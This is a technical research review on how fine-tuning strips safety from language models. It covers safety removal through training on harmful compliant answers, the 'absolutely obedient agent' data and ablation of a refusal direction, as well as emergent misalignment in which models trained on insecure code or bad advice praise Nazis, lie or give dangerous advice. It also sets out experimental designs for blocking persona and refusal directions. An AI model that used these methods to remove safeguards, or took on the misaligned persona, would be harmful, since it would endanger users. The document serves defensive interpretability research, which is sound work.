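# Blocking misaligned-persona and refusal directions during fine-tuning: what it shows about how safety is lost

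## Two ways fine-tuning undoes safety, and the directions linked to them

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to a particular job. Before this, developers give chat models safety training so that they refuse requests for help with malware, fraud or violence. Fine-tuning can undo this in two ways. Training a model on answers that comply with harmful requests (*harmful fine-tuning*) makes it refuse far less, which is called *safety removal*. Training it on one kind of bad output, such as code with security holes (*narrow fine-tuning*), can lead it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

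Researchers have also linked each failure to a *direction* inside the model, an internal coordinate that they can measure and change. They can therefore hold that coordinate fixed during fine-tuning and see which failure still occurs.

### Safety removal

The founding result comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies graded 5. Training on ten pairs raised this rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. The GPT-3.5 Turbo training cost less than $0.20, and the Llama training took five weight updates.

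Fine-tuning can undo safety even when the training data doesn't look harmful. Ten examples that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to identify as an "absolutely obedient agent", none of them toxic, raised its harmfulness rate to 87.3%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%.

Those models are old now, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) call aligned models "strikingly brittle" and list fine-tuning on a handful of examples among the simple ways to bypass their safety training. In the defence experiments of *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), harmful fine-tuning substantially reduced refusal under every method compared.

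*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, over harmful answers. The two versions differed mostly in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens. After that, the safety-trained model predicted the harmful text much as the base model did. In a second experiment, the base Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced each reply to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Much of what safety training adds could therefore be a habit of opening with a refusal, which would help explain why so little fine-tuning can undo it. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the model's predictions most at those opening tokens, and six updates raised the attack's success rate on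 Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the other failure in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaw. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a wider set of 48, as reported in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

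As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Since the answers were the same in both datasets, the code alone could not explain the broad misalignment. The researchers guessed that insecure code given without a reason implies malice, and that the educational request removes this implication.

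The control has held up only partly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but 7.1% when they worded the questions to resemble the training requests. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the same wording. The contrast did not appear in Nadaf's own runs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller open model from Alibaba. There, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

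The broader phenomenon does not depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, which worked better than the code. Much of the later work therefore uses datasets of bad medical, financial or sports advice.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment with risky financial advice but found it sensitive to surface features of the data. Their misaligned model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of good advice, but most of that recovery vanished once they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers. This is more reason to distrust quick reversals than to doubt emergent misalignment itself, which many groups have now produced.

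### Thin layer or shared core?

These results are hard to reconcile. Fine-tuning removes refusal within a few updates, which suggests that safety is a thin layer over a model that is otherwise much the same. Yet fine-tuning on code changes how a model talks about gender roles or making money, which suggests that the training changed something deep that many kinds of behaviour share. Both kinds of training may act on one underlying mechanism. Alternatively, refusal and general good conduct may be separate and fail separately, or neither may have a single location and the model's values may be spread across the network.

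Models' behaviour gives some hints that emergent misalignment is separate from the loss of refusal. Rao and colleagues tested their emergently misaligned models on a standard benchmark of harmful requests and found that the models' handling of such requests had hardly changed, even though they answered innocent questions harmfully. Wang and colleagues ran their bad-advice training on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. Emergent misalignment therefore cannot be only the loss of a trained habit of refusing, because that model had no such habit.

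The two ways of losing safety could still have a common cause, because one internal change could have different visible effects depending on the training data and the question the model is asked. Testing for a common cause requires some way of intervening inside the model.

### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text through a stack of layers. At every token it keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Writing $x^{(l)}$ for the vector at the start of layer $l$,

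$$\tilde{x}^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}, \qquad x^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}^{(l)}),$$

where the attention term brings in information from earlier tokens and the MLP term is a further computation on the current one. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the vector has 5,120 entries and passes through 48 layers. Later layers see the work of earlier ones only through this stream, which makes it a natural place to look for, and to interfere with, whatever controls a behaviour.

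A direction is a unit vector $\hat{r}$ in this space. The model's coordinate along it is the dot product $\hat{r}^\top x$, a single number at each token and layer. Interpretability researchers commonly hypothesize that models represent many concepts this way, with the coordinate increasing as the concept is more strongly present.

The simplest recipe for finding a direction is the *difference of means*. Take two sets of inputs that differ in the property of interest, record the residual stream on each, and subtract the averages:

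$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{t \in D_1} x(t), \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{t \in D_2} x(t).$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat{r}$. This method takes little compute, but anything that differs on average between the two sets ends up in $r$, including topic and tone. Researchers therefore need to test whether changing a direction found this way changes the model's behaviour.

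Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the recipe to refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a difference of means at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They kept the one vector that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with little other change to the model. In all 13 open chat models they tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing this *refusal direction* sharply reduced refusals on 100 new harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so the intervention had not simply broken the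 models.

Researchers have used the same subtraction on emergent misalignment, with a misaligned model's good and bad answers as the two sets. The best-known misalignment direction, however, comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Each item, called a latent or feature, has its own direction. Researchers work out what the items track after the dictionary is trained, so they don't have to choose a concept to look for in advance.

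Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared each latent's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then tested whether adding each latent's direction to the original model caused misalignment, and whether subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed it. Of the ten latents that stood out, they named the strongest the *toxic persona* feature. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and to jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a role. Its rise in activity separated every misaligned model in their set from every aligned one.

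The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during its original training, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a bad character because that character makes the advice more probable, and this strengthens the character's other habits too. That would explain why the effect is so broad. But "the persona direction" is often shorthand for a small group of related directions, since several of the other nine latents track sarcasm and different latents produce different kinds of misbehaviour.

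### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Experiments on these directions differ in how they fine-tune, and the difference affects the results. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory, freezes the original weights. For a frozen matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ it learns only a correction,

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. For a square matrix 5,120 wide, a rank of 32 means training about 330,000 numbers instead of 26 million. Most academic work on emergent misalignment uses LoRA because it is so much cheaper, whereas the Llama-2 results from 2023 on safety removal came from full fine-tuning.

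Hu and colleagues' expectation that LoRA approaches full fine-tuning as the rank grows may not hold for emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code both ways and got 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. LoRA moved the model's internal state towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved it slightly away. Full fine-tuning does not prevent misalignment in general, since the model it produced from bad medical advice gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. Results obtained with LoRA may therefore not carry over to full fine-tuning, though this evidence comes from one model family and some of the runs used a single random seed.

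### How researchers score misalignment

Most studies follow the scoring rule of Betley and colleagues. A second language model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50. The coherence condition keeps a damaged model's gibberish from being counted as misaligned.

The resulting percentages are less comparable than they look. The original GPT-4o result was 20% or 6%, depending only on the choice of questions. Denominators also vary. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated an earlier experiment, the same run gave 6.6% as a share of coherent answers and 4.8% as a share of all answers. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter judge. Nadaf found that the judge in his experiments used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a cut-off at 30 mostly measured how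 often it gave one particular score.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, among them deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often differed widely in which behaviours had grown worse.

Safety removal has its own measures, usually the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or the share it answers harmfully, and these can give conflicting results. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, refusals fell after harmful fine-tuning, but for some defences a keyword-based harm score stayed level or dropped, because counting words is a poor test of whether an answer is dangerous.

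For these reasons, comparing rates between studies is of little use. The useful comparison is between a constrained and an unconstrained run of the same fine-tuning, with the same questions and judge.

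## What the experiment is and what each result would mean

A researcher fine-tunes a model twice on the same data, once without constraints and once while holding one internal direction fixed, and compares how much safety the model loses each time. The experiment has four versions, one for each combination of two kinds of fine-tuning and two directions.

| | Persona direction held | Refusal direction held |
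|---|---|---|
| **Narrow fine-tuning** | Does emergent misalignment need a change of persona? | Does emergent misalignment need a change in refusal? |
| **Harmful fine-tuning** | Does safety removal need a change of persona? | Does safety removal need a change in refusal? |

The two *matched* cells block the direction that researchers already link to each failure: the persona direction during narrow fine-tuning, and the refusal direction during harmful fine-tuning. They test whether that link is causal during training. The two *crossed* cells swap the directions to test for a common cause, since blocking the persona direction should not affect safety removal unless the two failures share some mechanism.

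### Four ways to hold a direction

Let $x$ be the residual-stream vector in the model being trained, and $x_0$ the corresponding vector in a frozen copy of the original model, given the same text. Their coordinates along the direction $\hat{r}$ are $c = \hat{r}^\top x$ and $c_0 = \hat{r}^\top x_0$. "Holding" the direction can mean any of four operations that behave quite differently.

*Projecting out* sets the coordinate to zero:

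$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x = x - c\,\hat{r}.$$

Arditi and colleagues applied this to finished models. Nadaf applied it on every forward pass of training, removing several directions at once with $x' = x - QQ^\top x$, where the columns of $Q$ are the directions. This also blocks the training signal along those directions. Training sends gradients (information on how each weight should change to reduce the loss) backwards through the model, and none can pass through a coordinate that is always zero.

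*Clamping* puts the coordinate back where the original model had it:

$$x' = x - (c - c_0)\,\hat{r}.$$

A softer version leaves the vector alone and adds a penalty to the training loss. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, use

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum |c - c_0|,$$

summed over all layers and all tokens of the answer, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, instead square the movement and measure it across several refusal directions together.

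A *one-sided penalty* acts only on movement in the harmful direction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max(0,\; c - c_0)^2.$$

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses this form, with the activity of sparse-autoencoder latents in place of $c$. If a coordinate falls as the model gets worse, $c$ and $c_0$ swap places.

*Steering away* subtracts a fixed amount $s$:

$$x' = x - s\,\hat{r}.$$

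Steering shifts the coordinate without fixing it. Gradients still flow, so the weights can learn to cancel the shift.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Let $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, so the first number is the persona coordinate, and let the second represent whatever else the narrow task needs. Suppose the original model produces $(2, 1)$ on some question, and the training loss grows with the squared distance between what later layers receive and $(5, 4)$.

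| Operation | Later layers receive, before training | Later layers receive, after training | After training, constraint switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Projecting out | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Clamping | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| One-sided penalty, λ = 1 | (2, 1) | (3.5, 4) | (3.5, 4) |
| Steering away, s = 4 | (−2, 1) | (5, 4) | (9, 4) |

Under projecting out and clamping, no gradient reaches the persona coordinate, so the weights still produce the original 2 once the constraint is removed. The penalty leaves the coordinate between 2 and 5. Minimising $(c-5)^2 + \lambda(c-2)^2$ gives 3.5 for $\lambda = 1$ and 2.3 for $\lambda = 9$, and no finite strength gives exactly 2. Under steering away, the weights learn to produce 9 so that later layers still receive 5 after the subtraction. Once the steering is removed, the persona is stronger than it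 would have been without any intervention. Drake and Eberstadt propose this kind of compensation to explain why steering away raised misalignment in one of their experiments.

Clamping and the one-sided penalty differ when training improves the model. If the data lowered the persona coordinate from 2 to 1, clamping would force it back up to 2, while the one-sided penalty would leave it at 1.

The example makes blocking look easier than it is, because the two numbers can't substitute for each other. In a real model, training might produce the same bad answers through other directions or through layers after the constraint.

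### Why zeroing suits one direction and not the other

Emergent misalignment raises the persona coordinate, so setting it to zero works against the damage. As far as anyone knows, a safe model doesn't need a villainous persona to be active. Projecting out the persona direction is therefore a reasonable way to test whether blocking it protects the model.

Refusal is the opposite case, because the model needs a high coordinate to refuse. Suppose harmful requests give a refusal coordinate of 5, harmless ones give 1, and the model refuses above 3. Harmful fine-tuning might lower the 5 to 1. Projecting out the refusal direction sets it to 0, so the model stops refusing before training begins. Zeroing the direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, therefore itself removes safety. Only clamping, which keeps the coordinate at 5, can test whether preserving the direction protects the model.

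Zero is also an arbitrary value to set a coordinate to. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations lie far from the origin, so a coordinate of zero need not mean that the behaviour is absent. One model they tested produced gibberish when they zeroed its refusal direction, but coherent text when they set the coordinate to its average on harmless requests. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat zeroing, averaging and swapping in another prompt's value as different doses of one intervention, and the dose from zeroing varies from prompt to prompt. In the example above, zeroing overshoots by moving a harmful request's coordinate past that of a harmless one.

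A researcher could still project out the refusal direction during harmful fine-tuning and switch the projection off before testing. Refusal might well return, but that would be little evidence about whether clamping the direction protects refusal. With the direction projected out, the model already complies with the training requests, so it has little to learn from the examples. With the direction clamped, the model keeps refusing and the loss stays high, so training strongly favors any other change that would make the model comply.

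This shows a second difference between the two rows of the design. Emergent misalignment is a side effect, since a model can learn to write insecure code without learning to praise Nazis. Harmful fine-tuning usually trains the loss of safety directly, because its examples show the model complying with harmful requests. A constraint that fully blocked that loss would have to stop the model from fitting its training data. Harmful fine-tuning will therefore probably be harder to block, even if refusal turns out to have a single, well-defined location in the model.

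Some changes to the experiment would make the two rows more comparable. One is to mix a few harmful examples into an ordinary task and check that the model still learns the task, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in part of their study of frozen layers, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. Another is to train on some kinds of harmful request and test on others. Benign fine-tuning that happens to weaken refusal is probably the closest match, because the damage there is also a side effect.

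### What each account predicts

| Account | Narrow, persona held | Narrow, refusal held | Harmful, persona held | Harmful, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Two mechanisms | Blocks | No effect | No effect | Blocks |
| Distributed values | No lasting block | No lasting block | No lasting block | No lasting block |
| Persona controls refusal | Blocks | No effect | Blocks | Blocks |
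| Refusal controls persona | Blocks | Blocks | No effect | Blocks |

Under the strict form of the shared-mechanism account, the two directions both measure a single internal variable, something like a general setting for good or bad conduct, and both kinds of fine-tuning do their damage by changing it. Holding either direction fixed would then keep the variable fixed and prevent the damage in all four combinations of direction and fine-tuning.

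If safety is lost through two separate mechanisms, fine-tuning on bad advice acts through the persona direction and fine-tuning on compliance acts through the refusal direction. Holding a direction fixed would then protect only the behaviour that depends on it, so it would work in the matched cells (persona direction with bad advice, refusal direction with compliance) and have no effect in the crossed cells.

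If values are spread through the network, each direction carries only a small part of them. Constraining a direction might delay the damage by blocking the quickest way to produce it, but with more training the model would reach the same behaviour another way. The prediction should therefore specify the length of training, because a test after a few updates could show the constraint working in every condition and look like strong support for a shared mechanism.

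The last two rows describe one mechanism feeding into another. Suppose a bad persona both switches off refusal and causes other misconduct, and that harmful fine-tuning works by strengthening it. Holding the persona direction fixed would then prevent both failures. Holding the refusal direction fixed would keep the refusals but let the persona strengthen, so the model would decline to help with malware but still give malicious answers to innocent questions. This one-way dependence is a weaker kind of sharing than the strict version, and arguably more plausible. The reverse is also possible. If the refusal direction tracked a general sensitivity to harm, and losing it let the bad persona through, holding the refusal direction fixed would prevent both failures.

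Another possible result is that blocking works only for the persona direction during narrow fine-tuning. This could mean that emergent misalignment has a definite location while refusal is spread out. But one would expect the same result if harmful fine-tuning is harder to block because it trains the damage directly, so this result is the least useful for telling the accounts apart.

Interpreting the crossed cells requires two measurements. The first is how far the held coordinate moves in the unconstrained run. If it doesn't move, clamping it changes nothing. This may well happen with the refusal direction in narrow fine-tuning, since Rao and colleagues found that emergently misaligned models handled harmful requests much as before. The null result would still be informative, because a coordinate that doesn't move can't mediate the effect. Projecting out the direction, however, changes the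 model whether or not training would have moved the coordinate.

The other measurement is the angle between the two directions. If $\hat{p}$ is the persona direction, projecting it out changes the refusal coordinate as well:

$$\hat{r}^\top x' = \hat{r}^\top x - (\hat{r}^\top \hat{p})(\hat{p}^\top x).$$

If the two directions have a cosine of 0.3 and the persona coordinate is 5, blocking the persona direction lowers the refusal coordinate by 1.5. An apparent link between the two mechanisms could therefore be only an overlap between the two measurements. Researchers can remove the overlapping part and repeat the run, as Nadaf did for a direction linked to the model's ordinary assistant character. Perpendicular directions may still interact through later layers, so removing the overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate.

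### When holding a direction fails to block

If blocking a direction doesn't prevent the loss of safety, the direction may play no causal part in that loss, or the researcher may have blocked the wrong direction. The chosen direction may track topic or tone, or it may come from the wrong dataset. For example, Drake and Eberstadt found that removing a direction derived from insecure code did not correct a model trained on bad medical advice. Refusal may also depend on more than one direction, which is why Asif and Amiri constrain a subspace. Researchers can catch many of these errors by adding and removing the direction in a finished model before they train with it blocked.

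The problem may instead be the operation used to hold the direction. Zeroing the refusal direction and steering away from the persona can both make matters worse. Where the constraint acts also matters, since Nadaf's projection had no effect when he applied it to the weight gradients instead of the activations. A description of an experiment is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the persona direction was held, in which layers and at which tokens.

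The third possibility is rerouting. Ustaomeroglu and Qu set out three ways in which a behaviour might return despite a penalty:

- The features might drift during training, so that the penalised coordinate no longer tracks what it used to.
- The model might use other directions in the same layer that the constraint doesn't cover.
- Layers after the constraint might learn to produce the behaviour on their own.

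Each possibility has its own test. Repeating the steering test on the trained model shows whether the direction still controls behaviour. Searching that model for new directions can reveal substitutes. Freezing the later layers shows whether the recovery depends on them, although the model may then recover elsewhere. When Lee and colleagues froze the layers they had identified as important for refusal, the point at which they could restore refusal moved above the frozen layers.

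Rerouting and distributed values can look alike in this experiment, which is probably the hardest ambiguity in the design. A behaviour will survive the loss of one direction whether it depends on ten or on thousands. Widening the constraint step by step can distinguish the two cases. If adding a modest number of newly found directions restores a lasting block, the mechanism is compact and the first constraint was incomplete. If protection grows only as fast as it would with random directions, the values are spread out. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took one such step, and the wider constraint kept misalignment lower.

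Models can also compensate for a disabled component without learning. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer causes another to have a larger effect. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts were already counteracting the disabled one, so removing it just leaves their effect unopposed. Either way, disabling a component can make it look less important than it is. Running the constrained model before fine-tuning separates this fixed compensation from learned rerouting.

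### When a block succeeds for the wrong reason

A test of misalignment alone can't distinguish a constraint that blocks only the damage from one that stops the model from learning anything, as a learning rate of zero would. This is a real concern because Nadaf's projection removed the narrow trained behaviour along with the broad one.

Researchers need to check whether the model still learned the narrow skill. For insecure code, this is fairly easy to measure separately from the model's conduct, because a researcher can scan the code for security holes. It is much harder for bad medical advice. If researchers measure skill by how misaligned the medical answers are, anything that improves the model's conduct will automatically lower its measured skill. Counting factual errors would be a better measure. With harmful fine-tuning alone, the skill and the damage are the same thing, which is another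 reason to mix in an ordinary task.

A block may also hide the behaviour instead of preventing it. If a researcher tests the model while the projection is still running, a good result could mean that the projection is masking misalignment the weights have learned. Testing with the projection off rules this out, but the behaviour may still appear only with a particular kind of prompt, as it did in some of the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained. Nadaf suggests also adding the persona direction back in increasing amounts to see how much it takes to bring out the misalignment. A model that needs no more than before has probably not lost much.

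Finally, an intervention can work through mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion for experiments that copy part of one activation into another. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts a case in which changing one direction inside a component cut a measure of the model's output by 46.7%, while replacing the component's entire output had a far smaller effect. Changing the direction had activated a normally dormant pathway. Projecting out a direction during training is a different operation, but even if it prevents a behaviour, that doesn't prove the behaviour normally develops through that direction.

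### The controls

A convincing run of any cell needs these comparisons:

- **A random direction.** The researcher repeats the run with random directions of the same number, in the same layers and with the same operation. If they block as well, the effect comes from constraining the model at all.
- **The narrow skill.** The constrained model should still learn what the data teach, by a measure that doesn't depend on its general conduct.
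- **The constraint switched off.** The main test should run on the trained model alone. A second test with the constraint on can show how much the constraint is masking.
- **Longer training.** Several checkpoints, some well past the point where the unconstrained model is fully damaged, show whether the block lasts.
- **Harmless data.** The same constraint on a matched benign dataset shows what it costs an ordinary user. Domingues and colleagues build such pairs into their benchmark.

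The random control is weaker than it sounds. In a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, four random directions contain, on average, 4/5,120 of the vector's squared length, or less than 0.1%. Projecting them out barely changes the model, whereas a persona direction may carry a good deal of what the model is using. A fairer control would remove an unrelated direction that the model uses equally heavily, such as one for sentiment or formality. For clamping, it would use a direction that would have moved just as far without the clamp. Nadaf acknowledges that he did not run a usage-matched control.

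Several independent random directions are also better than one. The whole experiment needs repeating with different training seeds, because testing the same model on more questions does not show whether another training run would have turned out the same way.

### The blocked fraction

The blocked fraction is the share of the damage that a constraint prevents:

$$\text{blocked fraction} = \frac{\text{rate unconstrained} - \text{rate constrained}}{\text{rate unconstrained} - \text{rate before training}}.$$

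The rate is the share of answers that are misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, or the share of harmful requests the model complies with after harmful fine-tuning. Suppose a model gives 2% misaligned answers before training, 42% after ordinary narrow fine-tuning, and 12% when a researcher holds the persona direction. The blocked fraction is (42 − 12)/(42 − 2) = 0.75. If holding a random direction gives 40%, its blocked fraction is 0.05, so most of the protection is specific to the persona direction.

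A value of 0 means that the constraint prevented none of the damage, and 1 means that it prevented all of it. A negative value means that the constraint made the damage worse. In this example, a constrained rate of 62% would give −0.5. A value above 1 means that the model behaved better after fine-tuning than before, which may be a sign that it now refuses everything or has lost some other ability.

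Ustaomeroglu and Qu report a similar measure but divide by the unconstrained rate without first subtracting the original model's rate. The two measures agree when the original model never misbehaves, as in their main experiment, but they can differ a lot for safety removal, since many models comply with some harmful requests from the start. If compliance rises from 20% to 60% without a constraint and stays at 20% with one, the constraint has prevented all of the damage. The blocked fraction is then 1, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu's measure gives 0.67.

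The blocked fraction can be high partly because the constrained model learned less, so it should also be measured at equal skill. Suppose the unconstrained model in the first example reaches 90% on the narrow skill and the constrained model only 60%. The researcher can go back to the point in training where the unconstrained model had also reached 60%. If 20% of its answers were misaligned at that point, the blocked fraction at equal skill is (20 − 12)/(20 − 2), or about 0.44, which means slower learning accounted for much of the original 0.75.

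The blocked fraction is also unstable when fine-tuning without the constraint does little damage, as is often the case in open models trained on insecure code. If misalignment rises from 0% to 2% without the constraint and to 1% with it, the blocked fraction is 0.5, but with 400 answers per model that is a difference of four answers. The blocked fraction also depends on how harm is measured. When Lee and colleagues froze layers during harmful fine-tuning, a safety classifier rated fewer answers as unsafe, but explicit refusals stayed near zero, so the same experiment would give two quite different blocked fractions.

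## Removing or adding a persona direction in a model that is already trained

Researchers can test a persona direction on trained models before they try to hold it fixed during training. They remove the direction from a misaligned model as it generates answers, or add it to a well-behaved one, and count the misaligned answers. These tests take far less compute than a training run because they don't change the weights.

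### Removing the direction from a misaligned model

Several later studies start from a 2025 result by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, using a rank-1 LoRA in nine of the model's 48 layers, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. They then averaged the residual stream separately over aligned and misaligned answers, and took the difference between the two averages at each layer as that layer's direction. Projecting each layer's direction out of that layer reduced misalignment to 0%, and projecting a single direction out of every layer reduced it to 1%.

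Removing the direction also reduced misalignment in a model it did not come from. A second fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, had a much larger LoRA with 336 adapters and gave misaligned answers 20.2% of the time. Removing the direction extracted from the small medical model cut this to 4.5%.

Drake and Eberstadt tried removal on a harder case, a Qwen2.5-32B model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Projecting out the model's own persona direction in a band of layers lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, a little under half the original rate, with no loss of coherence. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Removing the persona direction from every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent, so some of the further drop may come from damage to the model.

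### A persona taken from an untouched model

In both studies, the direction came from models that were already misaligned, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning created the direction or strengthened one that already existed. The subtraction may also have captured topic and tone.

Nadaf avoided both problems by extracting a persona from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any narrow fine-tuning. His method has four steps:

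1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation).
2. The model reads this answer back twice. In one reading the system prompt describes the speaker as dangerously reckless, and in the other as carefully cautious.
3. Nadaf subtracts the residual stream of one reading from the other and averages the result over the tokens of the answer.
4. He repeats this with other wordings of the two descriptions, stacks the differences, and keeps the four directions that account for most of their variation.

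The answer has the same tokens in both readings, so any difference in the residual stream must come from the information the model was given about the speaker.

He did this separately for four subjects, one of them code, and got a four-dimensional subspace for each. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the directions of two subspaces, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2 \rVert_F^2,$$

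the sum of the squared cosines between the two sets of directions, divided by four. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The average over pairs of subjects was 0.513, whereas random subspaces of this size would give 0.0008. So the untouched model seems to represent a reckless speaker in a similar way whether the subject is code or sports. Nadaf also built a subspace for writing style by the same method, and the part of the persona that the four subjects share had an overlap of 0.182 with it. The persona is therefore partly a matter of style, but mostly something else.

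Adding this persona direction to the original model made it misaligned. At five increasing strengths, the share of misaligned answers was 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any of these strengths. The fine-tuned model that Nadaf used for comparison gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time.

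Removal was much less effective. Projecting the persona subspace out of the finished misaligned model eliminated 36.0% of the misalignment (95% interval: 16.6% to 51.9%). Removing a random subspace made almost no difference.

Several things could explain why this is so much less than Soligo and colleagues achieved on the same base model. Nadaf removed the subspace at only three layers, and Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that the number of layers matters a good deal. A persona extracted before fine-tuning may also miss part of what fine-tuning built. Or the misaligned model may have other ways of producing the behaviour, though Nadaf accepts that his measurement can't distinguish this possibility from a weak intervention.

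### Producing misalignment and learning it

Removing a persona direction from a trained model tests whether the model uses that direction to produce misaligned answers, but not whether it needed the direction to learn them.

Soligo and colleagues trained a model with one rank-1 adapter in a single layer. Such an adapter can add only one fixed vector to the residual stream, in amounts that vary from token to token. That vector's cosine similarity with the misalignment direction at the same layer was only 0.04. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's vector cut misalignment by 30%, while removing it from the whole residual stream at that layer cut it by 76%. The stream also contains the output of the model's original layers, so the second removal takes out more than training added.

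A direction can therefore pass the removal test even if it isn't what training changed. It may be a late step that every harmful answer depends on, whatever led the model to give that answer. A model trained with that direction blocked might learn to use another.

Removing the persona direction after training can also understate its role. Fine-tuning could begin by strengthening the direction and then develop other ways to produce the same behaviour. Removing the direction afterwards would do little, even though training had depended on it at the start. Nadaf's results look more like this case, because the subspace accounted for about a third of the misalignment in the finished model, but blocking it during training prevented all of the misalignment.

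Adding a direction shows only that the direction is enough to produce misaligned answers at some dose. Nadaf's largest dose produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did, and Soligo and colleagues reached 50% misalignment by steering, compared with 18.8% in a fine-tuned model. Doses this high may push the model into states that fine-tuning never produces.

### Transplanting the direction into another model

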